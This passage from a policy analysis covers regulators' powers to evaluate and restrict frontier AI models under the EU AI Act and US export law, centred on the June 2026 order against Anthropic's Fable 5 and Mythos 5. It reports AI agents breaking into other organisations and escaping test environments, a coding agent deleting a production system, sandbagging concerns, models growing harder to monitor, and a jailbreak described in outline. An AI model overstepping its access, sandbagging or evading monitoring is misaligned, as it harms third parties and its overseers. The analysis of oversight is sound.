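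Commentators describe the power to restrict a model in different terms. Christoph writes that the AI Office can "require" action, while Soares (2026) says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that it can "ask" for it. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can block access to the market. The difference matters because Article 93 doesn't give the Commission a way to turn a model off itself, so a restriction works only if the provider obeys.

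A fine may not always be enough to make a developer obey. One with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If a restriction would cost it €1 billion in European sales, refusing would be cheaper, at least until the Commission fined it again. EU law often addresses this problem with periodic penalty payments, which add up for as long as a company refuses. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, complained that the AI Act and the draft rules both mentioned such payments without giving their grounds, procedure or maximum. The final rules don't give them either.

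### Access, experts and interim orders

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of evaluations and fines. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand source code, model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

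Both powers address problems that weaken ordinary tests. Uuk recalls that METR could not rule out sandbagging in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, partly because it had too little information about the model. Turning off the logs makes it harder for a provider to learn what the Commission is testing and adjust the model to pass. Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to both the version on sale and a version without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this explicitly, but it covers the weights and everything else necessary for the evaluation, so the Commission has a good argument for getting both versions.

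According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch business association AI & Partners argued that employee-level access was an inconsistent standard because it would vary between providers. It asked for access to be limited to what an evaluation needs. The final regulation keeps employee-level access as an option but requires it to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The association also objected that providers couldn't contest the terms before complying, and the regulation creates no procedure for doing so.

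The Commission made several other changes between the draft of March 2026 and the final text:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Usual way to choose experts | Open and transparent selection | Call for expressions of interest, with an optional standing list |
| Past contracts that count against independence | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
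| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's logs of the evaluation | Disable and remove | Disable |

The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators, so the panel could both issue the alert and supply some of the evaluators. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

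These rules create a practical difficulty, because the people who know leading models best have often worked with the companies that make them. For example, before appointing METR to evaluate a model, even one from Google, the Commission would have to consider METR's agreement with OpenAI, but it could still appoint METR. Uuk proposed letting evaluators come straight from industry until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that, with a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment. The final text contains neither rule. Since good evaluators are scarce, considering past ties case by case is probably wiser for now than excluding everyone who has them. Leaving out the ban is harder to defend, because an expert who hopes to join OpenAI soon after evaluating its model has a reason to be lenient.

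The regulation also lets the Commission issue an interim order, which can keep a model off the market before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. The order requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that, at first sight, shows an infringement of the Act. A provider that had followed every rule could therefore avoid an interim order even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

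A provider might also challenge such an order on other grounds. The regulation is an implementing act, meant to fill in the details of the AI Act, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim orders. The regulation also sets no penalty for disobeying one. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, so the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. Uuk supported the power but objected that it ends when proceedings open, even though a long investigation may follow. The Commission kept that limit, but it may matter little because Article 93 doesn't prevent the Commission from requesting a restriction during proceedings.

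### The company's right to answer

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence, and the Commission may extend the deadline for good reason. A separate rule in the AI Act, borrowed from EU product law, gives a provider at least ten working days to comment before a measure under Article 93 takes effect, except in urgent cases.

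A provider also has a right to see the evidence. It gets every document cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names in advance can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they are not allowed to share the contents with the provider. An expert could therefore examine a secret hacking test without revealing the tasks to the provider. But the provider's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a mistake in the test, would see only the redacted version. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel, so a provider may never learn how divided the panel was about an alert.

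The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation. Uuk had asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed. Without them, outsiders can't compare what the evaluators found with what the Commission did.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission has mostly asked questions and does not appear to have evaluated, restricted or fined any general-purpose model under these powers.

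The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. Under the Act's rules for finished AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, but a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine for ignoring one.

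By 11 September, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations during tests. That day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

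In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, says they had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) relays that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

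Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the new questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her staff were still analysing the answers to the first requests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that an investigation could follow, so the Commission had probably not yet opened formal proceedings.

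The AI Office also seems to be working out how to use its right of access. In late November it invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what such evaluators should see, how long they should stay and when a provider may censor their reports. OpenAI and four outside organisations had already settled some of these questions for themselves in their agreements of 16 November.

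Critics think the Commission is moving too slowly. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to verify what companies claim about their models, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations, as Uuk reports. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the Commission has enough power but the AI Office lacks political backing, money and expertise. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph.

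The Commission gives a reasonable answer to similar complaints about its enforcement against online platforms. It argues that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to improve services, not collect fines. According to inSüdthüringen, the Commission had been supervising platforms since 2023, but by December 2026 it had reached 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act and fined only three companies. Four months without a fine is not unusual by that standard.

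But the AI Office has less time than a platform regulator, because a two-year investigation could end with an order to withdraw a model that its maker has already retired. By Mätzler's date for the first requests, eleven weeks passed between them and Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon. During those weeks OpenAI began releasing two models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

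### Agents and the line between models and systems

The AI Act regulates a model separately from the product built on it. The powers in Articles 90 to 93 apply to the model. The product, with its tools, permissions and instructions, is an "AI system" with its own rules, which national authorities usually enforce. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, the EU's AI Office supervises a system instead if the same company or group also built the underlying model, according to Mondaq.

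OpenAI's own agents therefore come under the AI Office as both models and systems. If Harrow builds Mender on OpenAI's model instead of its own, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while a national authority supervises Harrow. When something goes wrong, each regulator may have only part of the relevant information. Mender may still delete a customer's database even if the model behaved well in an evaluation and Harrow followed every rule that applies to it. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage in one region of Amazon's cloud service. A test of the model alone, without access to live servers, would probably not have predicted the deletion.

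The Act's human oversight requirements would not help much with Mender either. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent fits none of these categories. Even for an agent that fits one, the requirements start only on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A national authority can order a system off the market, but it will find that harder to justify when few of the Act's requirements apply to the system.

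Duties to prevent misuse fall mainly on the company that made the model. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the maker of an agent has only general cybersecurity duties, aimed at older threats such as tampering with training data. The Act's list of attacks doesn't include taking over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Harrow could do more than OpenAI against this kind of attack, for example by limiting which websites Mender can open.

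The Commission could try to restrict agents through the company that supplies their model. For example, it might request that OpenAI require every API customer to add an approval step before an agent connects to outside machines. That would reach agents that national authorities don't know about, but it would also burden low-risk ones, such as a school's homework helper. Such measures make more sense when the danger comes from the model's own abilities, because every agent built on the model then shares the problem.

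Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to say how far a model's provider must foresee the agents that other companies will build, and what the provider must do about the risk of losing control of them. They also ask who is responsible when harm arises only from interactions between agents. The joint attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why this question is urgent. The AI Office could clarify these duties without new legislation, but it can't give itself powers over systems that the Act leaves to the member states.

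### Models that are not yet on the market

Unlike a medicine, an AI model doesn't need authorisation before it can be sold in the EU. The provider must assess the risks itself, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't say so explicitly, but it doesn't require a model to be on sale either. Even if Stan is right, a provider can release the model during the evaluation unless the Commission requests a restriction or issues an interim order.

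The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic made it a practical question whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to Soares, Google disclosed another case in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test.

Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act does not cover testing. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and it defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how its powers apply to unreleased models. On this view, a developer that tests a model in California and never sells it has no obligations to the Commission, even if the model breaks into the computer systems of a company in Paris.

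The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The Act gives this view some support, because the duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. The exclusion for testing also doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions, but this exception is of limited help because the Act defines such tests as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a laboratory.

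The Commission has the better argument about a model that its developer sells, or later sells, in the EU. It would make little sense to require safeguards against loss of control but ignore the months of training and testing when control may first be lost. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that never reaches the market, such as a research version that a company uses only to build the next model. A court might well find that such a model has no provider under the Act.

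Even with a ruling in its favor, the Commission would have few useful remedies. Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop the company from using it internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggested that regulators could require limits on internet access until the company solves its safety problems. Such a limit would suit agents in testing much better than a recall. But it would count as a measure to reduce risk, so the Commission would first need an evaluation that raised a serious concern. That evaluation would require access to a model that the developer may insist is outside the Act.

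The Commission also has to find out about incidents. It acknowledged in September that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson, asked that month whether the EU needed new safeguards, said it already had "everything in place".

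## Current United States law and the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

No federal statute lets an American agency restrict an AI model because of its results in a capability evaluation. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 18 days under export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

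### Voluntary testing and the executive order of 2 June

CAISI, the government's evaluator, tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot restrict them. Anthropic has signed such an agreement, as the Atlantic Council notes, so the department that restricted Anthropic's models was also the company's testing partner.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that extended this voluntary approach. It gave a group of agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up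 to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so a public release could come much later. The order sets no consequence for a bad result. If the NSA concluded that a model could take over power grids, the order would not stop the developer from releasing it on schedule. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

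The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models. An agency therefore can't rely on the order to create a licence requirement, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the order, Commerce demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence, which contradicted the spirit of the order but probably not its text.

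The order seems to be the main public guide to the framework. It doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, and it provides for sharing test results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't check the answer.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

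Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon has declined to discuss its contacts with the government, so most public information about its report comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

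News of the finding reached the White House on 11 June, but accounts differ on how. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call arranged for another purpose, and that officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

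| Date (Eastern Time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic's public statements |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak | Unnamed officials and people close to Amazon |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed sources close to Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order | Anthropic's public statement, and copies of the letter seen by reporters |
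| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Press reports; Anthropic confirmed the shutdown but not the hour |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved partners use Mythos 5 | Second Commerce letter and Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement for both models | Third Commerce letter and Anthropic's statement |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic's public statement |

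The 90-minute deadline, the best-known detail of the case, is also one of the less certain. It comes from people on Anthropic's side, who described a telephone call. If the call came at 1 p.m., the deadline would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the order arrived. Officials told Cai and Haslett they had spent much of the day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts may be true, since a series of tense calls could well have included an ultimatum.

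The letter is much better documented. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. According to Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy, the requirement applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement was therefore binding as soon as the letter arrived. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain what evidence pointed to that risk.

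### Why everyone lost access

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The order used this idea, so it covered an Indian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco as well as a French customer in Paris. It did not cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

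To comply, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality that evening. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

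The order might have affected fewer people if it had given Anthropic time to check users' identity documents. But a nationality limit would still have been a poor match for the reported danger. An American could also use a jailbreak to attack a hospital, and the order would have let him keep his access if Anthropic had been able to confirm his nationality. A limit on hacking features, or a suspension that openly covered everyone, would have better addressed the concern about safeguards. The limit on foreigners makes more sense if the concern was foreign intelligence.

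Some reports support that second explanation. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier for a similar reason (*They screwed us*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had won approval to give Mythos to 111 organisations and then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Some press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

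This would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict a version that Anthropic had deliberately released to selected partners with fewer safeguards. However, none of these reports is an official statement of reasons, and officials may have had several motives.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic first responded that the finding was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

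In its later, more detailed account, Anthropic was slightly less dismissive and acknowledged the exploit code. By then it had given the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but outsiders largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic showed her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Reuters, though most of them had presumably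 not seen the report.

Little is publicly known about the government's technical view. A White House official, speaking anonymously, told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The official didn't say what the NSA had concluded, or whether it had tested the model itself or only read the report.

The two sides also seem to have been judging the jailbreak differently. Anthropic measured what it had produced, which was little, while officials worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself says the model can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Even when a jailbreak has produced little of value, it is still necessary to find out whether the same method gives access to those capabilities.

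Whether it does depends on how far the jailbreak extends. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, such as most kinds of hacking. Anthropic said that its safeguards block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests within that margin. Amazon's success proves that the safeguards could fail on one kind of request, but not that they would fail on a request to break into a bank. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, but nobody could have ruled one out, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

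Anthropic has since proposed a scheme, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds to what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can learn of it. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because asking a model to fix a codebase takes no special skill. The scheme alone would not have settled the dispute, since someone must still decide how to weigh a low score against a high one.

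### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model.

Lutnick relented in two stages, beginning with a letter of 26 June that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because its users were known. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

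In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. That is a good result against one known technique, but it is little evidence about techniques nobody has tried. It also falls short of the perfect protection that officials had reportedly wanted.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "Mythos or Fable models", in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He set out three commitments that Anthropic had made, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

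- It would look for security risks and deal with them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The Atlantic Council says that Mythos 5 also remained available only to approved American organisations. If Commerce no longer required a licence, that limit depended on an agreement, though Anthropic could hardly ignore the agreement while Commerce could quickly issue another order.

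Anthropic published more specific promises of its own. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for joint research.

### What part a formal evaluation played

Evaluators had examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. Another told Axios only that the government had known about the release and had not objected. Anthropic would have a much stronger complaint if the government had approved the release. No federal official was legally required to approve or refuse the model, so the government may have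 said nothing either way.

The best evidence about the order is testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the department, and cited CAISI.

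His answer suggests that CAISI's work informed the order, but he identified no particular test or finding. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that he considered their review unnecessary for an order of this type. Four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, had already written to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who prepared them. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) also asks whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

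CAISI's one documented contribution came later and helped Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own evaluators thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary. CAISI or the NSA may still have reported something worrying before 12 June that the government kept secret.

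According to the public record, a private company's finding led to the order within about a day, and the known government evaluation supported lifting it. Evaluators advised Commerce, which made the decision, much as under the older rules for drugs and air pollution. But a company that disagrees with the FDA can read the committee's advice and the agency's reasons, while Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence.

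### Whether export-control law gave the power

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a rule in the Export Administration Regulations that carry out the Act, lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS gives this notice in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

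According to Just Security, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned physical goods bound for one country. For the government to apply the same tool to Fable 5, three further propositions must be true.

**The model must be something that export law controls.** The Act covers "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights plausibly qualify, but Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that the letter didn't identify any item that Fable 5 was necessary to make.

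**Using the model must count as exporting it.** Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they think BIS doesn't have that power yet.

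**The danger must justify a worldwide limit.** The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Danes. The government could say that a Chinese agent might work through a Canadian account, but BIS could use that argument to extend any limit on one country to the whole world.

The second proposition is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to Commerce, which is that access might eventually leak the technology through distillation. A rival laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and export rules still don't treat giving the finished program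 to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export of the source code. It is hard to see why the rules should treat the risk of distillation differently.

The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from the model might itself be controlled technology if it contained, say, information needed to build a restricted weapon. This argument avoids the problem of what counts as an export, because the answer certainly reaches the user. But the order restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers.

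Anthropic's supporters can argue that Fable 5 falls under the exemption in export rules for software already widely available to the public. The argument looks promising but is awkward to use, because Fable 5's users never received a copy of the software, so the exemption seems not to fit. But if Commerce insists that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the whole world on 9 June. The government would have to explain why access counts as a release for one rule but not for the other.

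The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving them the weights probably counts as releasing technology. A narrower order covering only those employees might have survived a legal challenge, and it would have left Fable 5 on sale.

Lawyers who have studied the order mostly doubt its legality, to varying degrees. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with free speech, since courts have treated published code as protected. Lawfare, writing before the letter was public, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework", meaning only that the argument isn't absurd. The House members also raised a procedural objection, reading the 2018 Act as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce names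 an emerging technology. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters need no such review. He may be right about the regulation, but his answer doesn't obviously cover the section of the Act that Lutnick also cited.

No court decided any of this while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted it a week later, which may well have made the case moot. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company losing sales every day has good reason to settle quickly rather than spend longer winning in court, so an order of doubtful legality can achieve its purpose without a court ruling on it.

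### The government's case and the critics' case

Officials faced a hard decision on the morning of 12 June about whether to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release and that safeguards made Fable 5 an exception. Then a company with skilled researchers and a large stake in Anthropic's success reported a way around those safeguards. Nobody could know within hours how far the method extended. An unnecessary suspension would cost Anthropic some weeks of sales, but during a delay someone might break into a bank or a power company. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls this a persuasive case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

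Officials also say they tried persuasion first. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to act and that the government then issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

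Uncertainty is a good argument for a short suspension, but the argument gets weaker each day because testers could have reduced the uncertainty. They could have run Amazon's prompts on weaker models, as Anthropic did, and tried to extend the technique to serious attacks. A week might have been enough for a first answer. The order had no end date and stated no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted, so the company had to negotiate over what would satisfy the government.

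Critics add that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, who had begun using the models to find flaws before attackers did. They also fear that the order rewarded companies for keeping quiet about the dangers of their models. Anthropic had announced those dangers and invited the government to test its models, and it lost its product, while competitors that said less about their own capable models kept selling them. An administration official replied through Axios that no other model had passed the level that Mythos set.

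An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic has challenged in court. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. No public document contradicts him, but his denial would be easier to believe if the government had published its evidence and the standard it applied.

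At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation improves national security.

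The order also made the voluntary process in the executive order of 2 June harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the process his company considered optimal, as Sobhan reports. No law required OpenAI to agree, but a competitor had just lost its two best models in an evening. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's pathway. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description of what a cautious company would do, but it overstates the law, since a developer may still release a model without asking.

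### State laws

States can't use export controls, and their laws on advanced AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency agency, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

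SB 53 does not bar a company from releasing a model after a bad finding. Suppose Harrow, the fictional maker of Mender, were large enough to fall under the law, and its tests showed that a new model could take over company networks. Harrow would have to disclose a summary of its assessment, but it could release the model the same day. The law would penalise the release only if Harrow had promised in its own framework to hold such a model back. Harrow could avoid the penalty by changing the framework first and publishing its reasons. If it broke its promise, it could face a $1 million penalty, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under these rules.

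New York came closer to a prohibition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to publish a bad test result and will face a penalty if they conceal it, but the state can't order the model off the market because of it.

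Two other California bills concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and damage. A developer that failed the assessment would not have had that defence but could still have sold the model. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. It would have regulated audits that other laws require and given auditors no power over the models they examine.

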